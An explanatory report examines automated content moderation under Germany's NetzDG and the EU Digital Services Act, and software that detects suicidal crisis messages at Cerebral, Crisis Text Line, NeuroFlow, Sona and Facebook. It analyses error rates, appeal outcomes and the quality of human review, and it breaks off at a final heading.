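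The main threat to these findings is that something else may have changed in the same places at the same time. The large inflow of refugees had ended in 2016, and Germany held a federal election in September 2017. Either could have changed the number of attacks in right-wing areas. But incidents rose in relative terms where many people voted for the AfD, and fell only where many followed it on Facebook. An event that calmed right-wing areas in general would not produce that pattern.

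A change at Facebook is harder to rule out. In January 2018, the company announced that it would show users more posts from friends and fewer from public pages. That could have reduced the reach of the AfD's page in the same municipalities where the researchers expected the law to matter most. They found similar results using the AfD's Twitter followers, but many of those followers probably live in the same places. They also date the drop from the last quarter of 2017, before Facebook's announcement. The fines had not taken effect by then either, so the law can explain the early drop only if platforms acted before the fines applied.

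The researchers suggest that the law made attacks harder to organise. The estimated reduction was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by individuals. But they knew the number of attackers in only 9% of incidents, and group attacks seem to have been more common among these, so the percentage reduction may not have been larger for groups. Surveys from 2016 and 2018 showed no sign that attitudes towards refugees had improved more among social media users than among other people.

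The study tests stricter moderation as a whole and cannot isolate the effect of human review. The same law also brought complaint buttons, deadlines, the threat of fines and additional removals, and platforms may have changed how they ranked posts. There was no comparison between platforms where people handled complaints and similar platforms that used only software. The closest evidence is that usage rose most on Instagram and Twitter, which relied more on users' reports and therefore probably more on human reviewers. That result concerns visitor numbers on four platforms, not hate crime.

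Jiménez Durán and colleagues also caution against reading their results as support for all moderation. In an index of freedom of expression based on expert opinion, Germany fell from third place in 2016 to seventeenth in 2020, although they do not know whether the law was a cause. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) suggest that language models could soften hateful posts instead of removing them. This would preserve more of what people want to say, but it would work badly for the woman who quotes the abuse she heard on the bus, because the exact words are her evidence.

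### One removed post under the Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has since replaced most of the German law. It focuses on how platforms explain, review and report their decisions, and sets no 24-hour limit for ordinary complaints.

Suppose Facebook's software removes the woman's post as hate speech. Under Article 17, Facebook must send her a clear and specific statement of reasons. It must tell her which rule or law the post supposedly broke, what facts the decision was based on, and how she can challenge it. Where relevant, it must also tell her whether software found the post and what part software played in the decision.

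Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives a Facebook user whose post was removed at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint contains sufficient grounds to conclude that the post broke no rule, Facebook has to restore it without undue delay. Under Article 20(6), suitably qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and platforms may not leave them entirely to software. People who reported a post can use the same procedure if the platform leaves it up.

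Software can still make the first decision alone, and a person has to be involved only if someone complains. Even then, the rule requires supervision by staff but does not explicitly require any of them to read the post and the surrounding conversation.

If Facebook rejects her complaint, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. Facebook has to engage with the body in good faith but does not have to accept its decision. She can also go to court.

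Her case may be counted in a total in Facebook's transparency report. Article 15 requires platforms to publish the number of complaints and reversals, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The largest platforms must break down these indicators by EU language and report the number of moderators they have and their qualifications.

Article 15 does not give a formula for the error rate, so readers need to check what the company counted. Suppose a company's software removes a million posts, 90,000 of them wrongly, and users get 15,000 of those restored. If the company counts only reversals, its error rate is 1.5%. If it has people label a random sample of the removals, the rate is about 9%.

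### Complaints without an explanation

A reviewer can use context only if the complaint system supplies it. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, the problem was that users could not explain their appeals or provide supporting evidence.

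Under such a system, the company could meet the act's requirement for human involvement by having a qualified person reread the woman's post, even if that person had no note from her explaining that she was quoting someone.

In 2025, Meta denied breaking the law and told DW that it had changed its appeals process since the act came into force. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of Meta's commitments legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box where users can explain their complaint and to let them attach up to three files. The woman could then write "I was quoting him" and attach a screenshot of the conversation.

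Meta also has to make it easier to report illegal content. Users will need two clicks to reach the form, instead of 11 to 20, and will no longer have to give a legal explanation or see a prompt urging them to consult a lawyer. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, the company had faced a possible fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or more than €12 billion. These changes could give reviewers better information, but they will probably also bring in more reports and longer complaints. The announced commitments do not cover how much time reviewers will have to handle these.

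### What an outside body decides

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, from April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre is one of the bodies certified under Article 21. Its staff judge whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own rules, taking human rights into account. It received more than 24,000 disputes and was able to consider about 12,400 of them.

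The table shows its decisions in cases where it could review the content.

| What the user disputed | Decisions after review | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech left up | 1,433 | 70% |
| Post removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Post removed under suicide and self-harm rules | 18 | 56% |
| Account suspended, all rules | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

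The share for hate speech left up ranged from 58% on YouTube to 83% on TikTok. The figure for suicide and self-harm is based on only 18 posts, so even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

In 72% of its 10,285 decisions, the Centre ruled for the user by default, without reviewing the content, because the platform had not sent it. Platforms lost 88% of disputes if these defaults are included, so that figure does not measure how often the Centre disagreed with them on the merits. Platforms failed to send content most often in disputes over suspended accounts. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Centre reports that platforms sometimes claimed they could not find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile.

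Even users who win a dispute may see no change. A Romanian user did get a TikTok account decision reversed after the Centre found that the post had not degraded anyone from a protected group. But after more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society organisations, the Centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. The act requires platforms to publish the share of such decisions they implement, but the Centre says it still does not get consistent data on this.

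Decisions took 65 days on average. If the woman turned to the Centre and Facebook did not send it her post, she could win by default more than two months later, long after the discussion of harassment on buses had ended, and still not get the post back.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The Centre decided against Facebook in 55% of the removals it reviewed, while Meta reports that about 91% of removals on Facebook are correct. Both figures can be accurate because people whose posts were harmless are probably more likely to dispute a removal, as with YouTube's appeals in 2020.

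If the outside reviewers are always right, then

overturn rate = (e × a) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

where e is the error rate among all removals, a is the share of wrong removals that users dispute, and b is the share of correct removals that they dispute. Very different error rates can produce almost the same overturn rate:

| Error rate, all removals | Wrong removals disputed | Correct removals disputed | Overturn rate |
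|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 0.1% | 55% |
| 9% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 54% |
| 55% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 55% |

With Meta's figure of 9%, a wrong removal would have to be about twelve times as likely to reach the Centre as a correct one, which is quite plausible. Meta's figure also covers the whole world and relies on Meta's own labelling, while the Centre's figure covers EU users and relies on the Centre's reading of Meta's rules. The Centre also has an interest in showing that people need its service.

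The selection is even stronger for hate speech left up. The three civil society organisations, which focus on hate speech, supplied more than 1,000 of the disputes over posts left up that the Centre reviewed. These groups look for clear violations and may choose the strongest examples. In other disputes, a non-profit reported racist comments posted on Instagram around a Champions League football match. The Centre found against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed, but that result cannot be generalised to all the comments that users report on Instagram.

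The disputes still help show where mistakes occur. One of the organisations, digiQ, submitted mostly Slovak hate speech that platforms' software had missed or that platforms had not assessed at all. The Centre agreed with digiQ in 84% of the reviewed cases, so platforms had left up many clear violations in Slovak. Only a random sample of posts would show how common such failures are.

### Approval without scrutiny

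A legal duty to involve people may achieve little if they simply approve what the software recommends. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people generally do badly. Worse, he argued, having a person involved makes a poor system look acceptable and lets its developers and the agencies that use it shift the blame to whoever approved the decision.

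Green's argument about governments also applies to Article 20(6). If a language model reads each complaint and recommends an outcome, and a reviewer confirms it with a click, the platform can claim that it did not decide solely by automated means. But if the reviewer has a few seconds per case and tends to trust the model, as people often did in experiments on automation bias, most of the model's mistakes will go uncorrected.

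One reply is that the law can specify the conditions for useful review. European data protection authorities have done this for a similar rule restricting decisions based solely on automated processing. They say that token human involvement does not count and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but its high-risk categories do not include ordinary content moderation.

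For complaints about posts, a regulator could require platforms to show reviewers the user's explanation and the whole thread, have them record their own judgement before they see the model's, and let them restore a post without a manager's approval. It could also set a minimum average time per case, though this would cost money. Reviewing 10,000 complaints takes 50 hours at 18 seconds each, the average for the Snapchat moderators, and 500 hours at three minutes each.

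Green would probably answer that better conditions don't guarantee better decisions. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The two positions are compatible if regulators test whether the specified conditions work.

Agreement rates alone would not be enough for such a test, because reviewers who confirm 98% of a model's recommendations may have an excellent model or may not be reading the posts. An auditor could tell which by adding 100 wrongly removed posts to the queue, each with a recommendation to uphold the removal. Attentive reviewers would restore most of them, while reviewers who approve every recommendation would restore none.

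### Checking a sample in the United Kingdom

Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, recommends some earlier human checks in its codes of practice. It advises certain services to compare uploaded images with a database of known child sexual abuse material and have moderators review an appropriate proportion of the matches. The proportion should depend on how accurate the software is, and moderators should prioritize the matches most likely to be wrong. In 2025, Ofcom proposed that people also check a share of the results from software that detects other illegal content, including posts that encourage suicide. Companies may use other methods if they can show that these meet their legal duties.

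This kind of check does not depend on complaints. If part of the sample is random, the platform can also estimate its error rate, which it cannot do from appeals. For example, if 9% of removals are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 90 mistakes, and the platform could estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. At a minute per post, the review would take about 17 hours. But a sample of removals would not include the Slovak hate speech that the software missed.

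## Crisis messages at an American telehealth company

Cerebral treats mental illness online, and its patients can send chat messages to their care staff. Most messages are about things like appointments and medication, but a few come from people who are thinking of killing themselves. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes Crisis Message Detector 1, the software Cerebral used to find these messages sooner. Specialists read every message it flagged before anyone contacted the patient. Unlike most studies of suicide detection, this one covers a system in daily use, with results for real messages from all of October 2022.

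### The path of one message

Suppose a patient writes at 2:03 p.m., "I feel terrible and I can't take three more hours of this." The software first compares her message with a list of 275 words and phrases that often appear in crisis messages. "Feel terrible" is on the list, so the message passes this filter. The filter would probably have stopped "I'm tired of being alive", because that phrase was not on the list.

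Next, a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, adds up weights for the words and phrases in the message and converts the total into a probability. It uses only the text of that message, not the patient's history or the rest of the conversation. The developers trained the final version on 1,202 messages that people had labelled.

A script runs every ten minutes and scores the latest messages. If a patient's message scores above the threshold, the script posts it to a channel on Slack, a workplace chat program. Cerebral's crisis specialists see the text, the time it was sent and a link to the patient's medical record. A specialist clicks "appropriately flagged" or "inappropriately flagged", and the software stores the answer, which the developers can use to retrain the model.

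If Cerebral's software does not flag a crisis message, the specialists usually still receive it, but later. Support staff read the message in the ordinary chat, and company policy requires them to pass every crisis message to the specialists.

### Twenty false alarms for one miss

To choose a threshold, the developers asked six people, including clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one real crisis. The group discussed the answers and settled on 20.

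This ratio implies a threshold. If a message has a probability p of being a crisis, flagging it produces a false alarm with probability 1 − p, at a cost of 1. Leaving it unflagged produces a miss with probability p, at a cost of 20. Flagging is the better choice when

20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21 ≈ 0.048

For a message with a 0.10 probability of being a crisis message, the expected loss is 0.9 if the software flags it and 2 if it doesn't, so the software should flag it. At a probability of 0.02, the expected losses are 0.98 and 0.4, so the software shouldn't flag it. The calculation works only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

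The ratio of 20 reflects how Cerebral works: a flag only sends a message to a specialist, and other staff still read the rest. If they didn't, missing a crisis message would be worse, and the ratio should be higher. The developers do not mention asking any patients about the ratio.

### A month of messages

In October 2022, Cerebral's patients sent 102,471 messages, about 0.5% of which were crisis messages. The table shows how the system handled them. The number of flags is calculated from the reported precision.

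| Stage | Messages | Crises among them |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by patients | 102,471 | 533 |
| Passed the filter | 9,795 | 529 |
| Flagged for specialists | about 780 | 516 |

The published recall is 97.5% and the precision is 66%. Specialists received about 25 flags a day, of which 16 or 17 were correct. At a minute per message, reading the flagged messages would take 13 hours over the month, compared with about 1,700 hours for all the patients' messages. The workload was small partly because the filter had already discarded nine in ten messages.

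The developers' ratio of 20 false alarms per missed crisis allowed for a lower threshold. The model scored 13 crisis messages too low, and catching them would have been worth up to 260 more false alarms. That many would have roughly doubled the number specialists read, to about 17 a day. The filter stopped four other crisis messages, which no threshold could have recovered.

A flag could be correct even if the patient was not suicidal, because the developers also counted thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence, self-injury without suicidal intent, and ambiguous messages such as "I need help".

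The recall is less certain than the precision, because specialists labelled the flagged messages but nobody systematically checked the rest. Swaminathan and colleagues learned of a missed crisis only if support staff reported it, and they assumed that all other unflagged messages were harmless. If staff had overlooked crises in 0.1% of the unflagged messages, about 100 more misses would lower recall to 81%. Staff who know that software is screening for crises might also become less alert, which would reduce the number of recorded misses and make the software look better.

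Specialists could test this by reading a random sample of unflagged messages. If they read 3,000 and found no crisis, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged messages involve one. At a minute each, this would take 50 hours, nearly four times as long as reading the month's flagged messages.

### Figures that do not agree

The paper gives conflicting values for three of its basic figures.

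| Figure | First value | Second value | Better supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in the October test | 102,471 | 120,471 | 102,471 |
| Crises stopped by the filter | 4 | 28 | 4 |
| Threshold | 0.048 | 0.01 | neither |

The messages that passed the filter and the messages it stopped total 102,471, so the figure of 120,471 probably has two digits swapped. The filter's reported recall of 99.3% and the developers' review of 17 missed crises are both consistent with the filter having stopped four crises. In that case, the whole system caught 516 of 533 crises, a recall of 96.8%. The published 97.5% matches the model's recall on only the messages that passed the filter. If the filter instead stopped 28 crises, the system caught 516 of 557, or 92.6%.

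The developers calculated a threshold of 0.048 from the 20-to-1 ratio but report using 0.01, which would imply a ratio of 99 to 1 if the model were well calibrated. They chose 0.01 because it gave the lowest weighted total of errors on their data. With a poorly calibrated model, that method can give a different threshold from the calculation based on the ratio.

However, neither value fits the reported scores. A quarter of the harmless messages in October scored above 0.069, so either threshold would have flagged more than 2,300 of them, but specialists saw only about 265 false alarms. Perhaps the real threshold was higher, or the reported scores came from a different version of the model. This problem affects the precision less, because the precision is based on what specialists clicked when they read the messages.

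### Why the earlier test looked worse

In an earlier test on 481 messages, precision was 35%. Precision was nearly twice as high in practice, but the two figures can't be compared directly because they come from very different collections of messages.

Crises made up a third of the earlier test set. The model caught 99% of them but left only 12% of the harmless messages unflagged (its specificity), so it flagged about nine messages in ten. Its precision was almost the same as the 33% that flagging every message would have given. In October, only 5.4% of the messages that passed the filter were crises, which would have lowered precision to about 6% if specificity had stayed at 12%. Precision was 66% because specificity had risen to 97%.

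Swaminathan and colleagues attribute this rise mainly to messages that were easier to classify. Because crises are rare, the developers had supplemented the training data and the earlier test with messages that patients sent in the week before a recorded crisis. Some of these were harmless but troubling, such as one from a patient who no longer wanted anything and sensed danger. A message thanking staff for arranging a meeting is much easier to classify.

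This can explain only part of the difference. Of the 820 harmless messages the developers had labelled, 579 came from a random sample of messages that passed the filter, much like those in October. If the model had done as well on these 579 as it did in October, its specificity would have been nearly 70% even if it had flagged all 241 of the others. That is far above 12%. A higher threshold in October would explain the rest, and would also fit the mismatch in the scores.

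As further evidence, the developers report that when they randomly removed harmless messages from the October data until a third of the remaining messages were crises, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.82, the same as in the earlier test. But removing harmless messages at random should barely change the AUROC, which measures how often the model scores a random crisis message above a random harmless one. Such a large fall suggests that the removal was not random. It may, for instance, have taken out mainly messages the model had classified correctly.

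### Nine hours and ten minutes

The best-known claim about the system is that it cut waiting times from 10 hours to under 10 minutes. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at the university where several of the researchers worked, made this claim. In the paper, the daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's click was 8 to 13 minutes in October 2022, and an internal analysis had found an average response time of over nine hours before the software.

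Most of the remaining delay came from the software. The daily median time from message to Slack post was 8 to 11 minutes, and the median from post to a specialist's click was no more than a minute. Because the script ran every ten minutes, a message waited about five minutes on average for the next run. Running the script every minute would have saved more time than removing the specialists. The quick clicks suggest that specialists often judged a flag from the message alone, before opening the patient's record.

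The earlier figure of nine hours is an average, while the later figure of ten minutes is a median. If nine patients get an answer after 10 minutes and a tenth waits 90 hours, the average is over nine hours although the median is 10 minutes. The earlier figure also covers responses to chat messages, possibly including routine questions that could safely wait until morning, while the later one covers only messages the software flagged. The later figure measures the time until a specialist labels the flag, which may be well before she reaches the patient.

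The study also had no control group, so other changes at Cerebral, such as hiring more staff, could have contributed. The authors had an interest in the result. Swaminathan and colleagues declared that seven of the 13 received a salary from Cerebral and owned equity in it, three worked there part-time, and another held stock options.

A large improvement is still plausible, because a message that would have waited in an inbox now reaches a specialist within minutes. Even if all 17 recorded misses waited nine hours and every flagged message took 10 minutes, the average for all 533 crises would be about 27 minutes. The developers did not measure whether patients were better off. They suggest studying hospital admissions and emergency visits. Trials of other ways to contact people at risk have counted suicide attempts.

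### Speed at Crisis Text Line and NeuroFlow

Crisis Text Line, an American service whose volunteers counsel people by text message, has a cleaner comparison because its figures use the same measures before and after it introduced its model. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, the model cut the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3. Three-quarters of them got an answer within 11 minutes, down from 35, so people who would have waited longest gained the most.

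Crisis Text Line uses triage, and a counsellor eventually answers every texter who stays in the queue. Its paper *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) describes how the service began in 2013 with a list of 50 words that staff chose largely by instinct, including "die", "cut" and "suicide". The list moved "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" to the front of the queue but did not move "I am walking towards the bridge" up at all. A later model learned from the opening messages of texters whom counsellors later rated high-risk. In a test on over 45,000 conversations, it reduced false alarms by 52% and the miss rate by 13%. If the 13% is a relative reduction, the model still missed 87 high-risk texters for every 100 that the word list missed.

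Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that another version, built with neural networks, identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk. The service said it could now answer 94% of high-risk texters within five minutes.

Triage changes the order of a queue but not the number of counsellors. Suppose ten people are waiting and a counsellor becomes free every three minutes. Moving the last person to the front cuts her wait from 30 minutes to three, but each of the other nine waits three minutes longer, or 27 minutes in total. This is worthwhile if she has just taken an overdose, but not if the software has wrongly flagged a message about a friend's death. A false alarm in triage therefore delays help for other texters, while at Cerebral it mainly takes up the specialists' time.

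NeuroFlow is a company whose app includes journaling exercises for patients. Healio's *Natural language processing could detect suicide risk missed by typical screenings* (2024) reports that when the company's software detects suicidal language, it emails crisis resources to the user within two minutes. A response team then evaluates the entry and takes the more intrusive step of contacting the patient. If the flag is wrong, the unnecessary email does only minor harm.

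The team's median response time was 2 hours 12 minutes during business hours and 12 hours 27 minutes outside them. For comparison, OpenAI aims to review ChatGPT's safety alerts within one hour. The quick clicks at Cerebral therefore depended on having specialists ready to read the flags.

The study covered 425 users whom the software had flagged. NeuroFlow's chief medical officer said that 58% of them might otherwise have gone unidentified, because they had not reported suicidal thoughts on a standard questionnaire, the PHQ-9. But that figure includes 81 people who had not completed the questionnaire in the previous 30 days. Of the 344 who had completed it, 167 (49%) reported no suicidal thoughts. Some of them may have hidden such thoughts or developed them later, and the software may have flagged others by mistake. Since the study included only flagged users, it can't show how many suicidal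 users the software missed.

### Telling imminent danger from other risk

Cerebral's software mostly had to separate crises from everyday messages. A crisis hotline has a harder task because many of its users are suicidal, and staff need to know which of them may attempt suicide in the next few hours.

Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, tested a model on 3,309 chats from SAHAR, an Israeli hotline with about 400 trained volunteers. All the chats involved some risk of suicide, which was imminent in 312. The model counted expressions associated with psychological theories of suicide, such as a specific plan or a tolerance for pain. A specific plan with intent was the strongest sign of imminent risk.

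Precision was 46.7% and recall 49.2%. At those rates, the model would flag about 329 of the 3,309 chats, 154 of them correctly, and miss 158 people in imminent danger. That is far too many for the model to decide who needs help, but it might still help a supervisor choose which chats to look at first. Its results can't be compared directly with Cerebral's, because a user who says she has thought about suicide but has no plan belongs in SAHAR's lower category but would count as a crisis at Cerebral.

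The model learned from people's decisions. A chat counted as imminent if a volunteer and a supervising professional had agreed to involve the police or the child protection service. *Text Psychometrics* used a similar standard for Crisis Text Line, where a supervisor may contact emergency services if a texter is in immediate danger and cannot make a safety plan.

Those decisions can be uncertain even when trained counsellors make them. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) studied SafeUT, a crisis chat service staffed by clinical social workers. The paper's neural model disagreed with the counsellors' ratings on 65 chats in a test set, and four reviewers reread those chats. They agreed with the model on 15 of the 32 chats it had supposedly missed. Of the 33 supposed false alarms, they agreed with it on 13, judging by the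 paper's table, or about 20, judging by its text. The model may therefore have been right on 43% to 54% of the 65 chats. Nobody reread the chats on which the model and the counsellor agreed, so any mistakes they shared were not found.

Researchers can avoid this dependence on staff ratings by recording what happened to patients afterwards. In *Building a Natural Language Processing Artificial Intelligence to Predict Suicide-Related Events*, Bhandarkar, Arya and colleagues (2023) collected 420 messages from patients who had a suicide-related event within the next 30 days and 420 from patients who did not. These outcomes are closer than staff ratings to what a clinic wants to predict. But half the messages in the sample preceded an event, so a model's precision would be much higher on this sample than in an ordinary inbox.

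### What language models add

A language model can recognise crisis messages that contain none of the 275 listed terms, and can interpret slang or a whole conversation. Recent tests suggest that these models miss few explicit crises, but many of the tests use artificial messages.

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a filter from Verily, a health technology company that employed most of the authors. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crisis messages, recall was 99.0% and specificity was 99.2%. On 794 messages from a dataset published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, recall was 98.2% but specificity was only 85.9%. The next table applies these rates to Cerebral's October messages and includes the actual results for comparison.

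| System and test | Crises flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral's software, October 2022 | 516 | about 265 | 66% |
| Verily's filter, rates from simulated messages | about 528 | about 800 | about 40% |
| Verily's filter, rates from NVIDIA's dataset | about 523 | about 14,400 | under 4% |
| OpenAI's moderation model, rates from simulated messages | about 223 | about 100 | about 69% |

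These estimates don't show that Cerebral's simpler software is better. The harmless messages in the NVIDIA dataset were probably harder to classify than requests to move an appointment, so Verily's filter might raise far fewer false alarms at Cerebral. But as in the earlier example of a million posts, small differences in specificity matter a lot. OpenAI's model has the highest precision because it flagged only one harmless message out of 900, but it missed more than half the crises.

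The results on the simulated messages probably overstate how well the models would perform on real ones. About 91% of the crisis messages expressed the danger directly, as in "I want to kill myself", while the harmless ones concerned subjects such as insurance and laboratory results. Nelson and colleagues conclude that people still need to review the alerts, because even the best models would raise many false alarms at realistic base rates.

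Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025) at NeuroFlow studied less clear-cut cases in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*. They asked five clinicians to rate the risk in 125 artificial journal entries, then compared the clinicians' consensus with the combined verdict of five OpenAI models, all since superseded. The models agreed with the consensus on whether to intervene in 92% of cases. They flagged 94% of the entries that the clinicians judged to need intervention and did not flag 91% of the others.

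Agreement with the consensus was 100% on the entries the clinicians felt most confident about, but 83% on those they felt least confident about. On those uncertain entries, the clinicians hardly agreed with each other about the level of risk (kappa 0.12). If a single clinician reviewed such an entry, a person would have the final say, but another clinician might well decide differently.

Instructions to a language model also need to define where the category begins. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, prompts without examples did not distinguish suicidal language well from depression or anxiety, so the researchers gave GPT-4o mini eight labelled examples. Cerebral's developers deliberately counted "I'm so depressed" as worth a specialist's attention, so flagging that message would be correct at Cerebral but a false positive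 in the study of adolescents.

### Reaching the person after a flag

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) followed what happened after participants using Sona, a mental health chatbot, were flagged for suicide risk. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, read each conversation after it ended and alerted clinicians to signs of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm. A separate alert went out if a participant reported thoughts of death or self-harm on the PHQ-9. As at Cerebral, the alerts appeared in a Slack channel, and a clinician then tried to contact the participant.

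In a set of conversations labelled by experts, the model flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and two of the 309 harmless ones. The second phase of the study recruited 650 people in July 2026, of whom 172 triggered at least one alert. They triggered 284 alerts in total, 50 of them from conversations. For the 91 alerts where the researchers could calculate a response time, clinicians first tried to make contact after a median of seven minutes. The researchers measured this from the alert, so it excludes the time between a disclosure and the end of the conversation.

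Clinicians reached only 73 of the 172 people, or 42%. In the first phase, when they relied mainly on phone calls, they had reached 25 of 81, or 31%. Text messages accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts in the second phase and probably helped, although the two phases also recruited different groups. The participants were research volunteers, and Cerebral's patients might be more willing to answer a call from their own provider. But a measure that ends when a specialist clicks doesn't show whether an attempt to contact someone succeeded.

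Staffing was also harder to plan for conversations than for questionnaires. The researchers could schedule the PHQ-9 for weekdays, when clinicians were on duty, and only 1% of its alerts came at weekends, compared with 16% of alerts from conversations.

Some participants clinicians reached said they appreciated hearing from a person, but several were surprised by the call even though the app had told them it might happen. One was uncomfortable giving emergency contacts' phone numbers to an unexpected caller. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the calls improved anyone's health.

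Clinicians completed 71 risk assessments in the second phase. In 30 they found no recent suicidal thoughts or past attempts, in 40 they found some risk but no current suicidal thoughts, and in one the participant was currently thinking of suicide. That participant had triggered an alert a month earlier and had not responded to calls, emails or texts. After the second alert, the participant answered by text, described concrete plans and declined to make a safety plan. The clinician contacted the county crisis service, which arranged for police to visit. The participant denied any intention of suicide, and the police did not take the participant to hospital.

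## Suicidal posts on Facebook and Weibo

Since 2017, Facebook has used software to look for signs of suicide risk in its users' posts. Unlike Cerebral's patients, who expect staff to read their messages, these users mostly write for their friends. Facebook's reviewers can ask the police to visit someone they believe is in danger. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, researchers have searched public comments and offered help to the people who wrote them. Both programmes contacted thousands of people who had not asked for help, and there is little evidence of what happened to them afterwards.

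### How Facebook finds and orders posts

Facebook users could already report worrying posts, but people reported many suicidal posts too late or not at all (Facebook, 2018). Facebook's engineers first looked for keywords and then trained a classifier. Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, explains that words such as "kill", "die" and "goodbye" are so common in harmless posts that early versions sent reviewers too many false alarms to be useful.

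The engineers solved much of this problem by training the classifier on different examples of harmless posts. They had been using posts from all over Facebook, most of which look nothing like a suicidal post. They switched to posts that users had reported as suicidal but reviewers had judged harmless, such as "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". The classifier could then learn what separates a joke about suicide from a sincere statement. It also learned any mistakes that reviewers consistently made when dismissing reports.

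The system the engineers described in 2018 scores a post's text and its comments separately. If the office worker posts "Three more hours of this and I'll kill myself" and a friend asks "Are you OK?", the comment raises the score. Another classifier learned from comments under posts that reviewers had referred for a possible in-person visit. Those posts tended to attract comments such as "Tell me where you are", while "Call anytime" was more common under less urgent posts. A final model combines the scores with details such as the time of day, the day of the week and the number of reactions. Text accounts for about 80% of the weight.

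Comments give the software some of the context that a single sentence lacks. It has less context when a person's friends do not reply, so it may be worse at finding isolated people.

Facebook sends posts that score above a threshold to trained reviewers, and its software moves the most worrying user reports to the front of the queue. Facebook staff call this second step "queue prioritization" (Gomes de Andrade and colleagues, 2018, cited in Halsband and Heinrichs, 2022, *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*). This step is a form of triage, whereas the decision to contact someone is made only after human review.

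Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, says that reviewers passed reports prioritised by software to local authorities twice as quickly as other reports. The software picks the most alarming reports, which reviewers would probably have acted on faster anyway, so this doesn't show that the software halved the delay.

### What reviewers can do

If a reviewer thinks the writer may be at risk, Facebook shows the writer helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, it may ask local emergency services for a wellness check, which usually means police or other first responders go to the writer's home.

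In November 2017, Rosen reported more than 100 wellness checks in a month prompted by automated detection. In September 2018, Card put the total since the programme began at over 1,000. Two months later, in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, spoke of 3,500 reports in a year, or about ten a day. At that rate, two months would have added only about 600, too few to explain the difference. Card's figure may have been out of date, or Card and Davis may have counted different things.

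By 2020, software seems to have been finding most of these cases. *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) reports that software detected over 80% of the American accounts that the company referred to local organisations and emergency services from August to October 2020.

The programme still runs. Meta's *Suicide prevention* page describes automated detection "in many countries", and staff review each case, whether a user or the software found it. Meta's chatbots have since also begun directing people who seem suicidal to helplines, and Instagram now notifies parents who supervise a teenager's account if the teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm. The page says that wellness checks have saved lives, but does not give their number or results.

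### Deletion without review in the European Union

Facebook did not introduce the programme in the European Union in 2017. According to Advisory Board (2019), the company's reason was that data protection law there restricts the collection of personal health details. *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* (Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, 2021) explains that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires specific consent to collect sensitive data, such as information about someone's mental health. TheJournal.ie reports that Facebook approached the Irish data protection regulator in early 2019 about expanding the tool, and introduced part of it in the EU in November 2020. The paper's description of the algorithm as banned in the EU is therefore too strong.

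That part could make a suicidal post less visible, or delete it if the software was very confident that the post broke the rules, but could not send it to a reviewer. The Independent's *Instagram adds new self-harm tools that can automatically detect dangerous content* quotes an Instagram executive as saying that human review was possible in the EU only if a user had reported the post.

Suppose a woman in Lyon wrote a post about killing herself, and nobody reported it. The software could hide or delete the post so that others wouldn't see it, but no reviewer could offer her help. The restriction spared her a stranger's assessment of her mental health, and perhaps a visit from the police, but it also made a friend less likely to see the post and reply.

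In April 2022, after talks with the British government and data protection regulator, the company began sending reviewers the posts that the software flagged in the United Kingdom. According to Mosseri's page at the time, this happened everywhere outside the EU. Meta's current page does not list the countries.

### What nobody has measured

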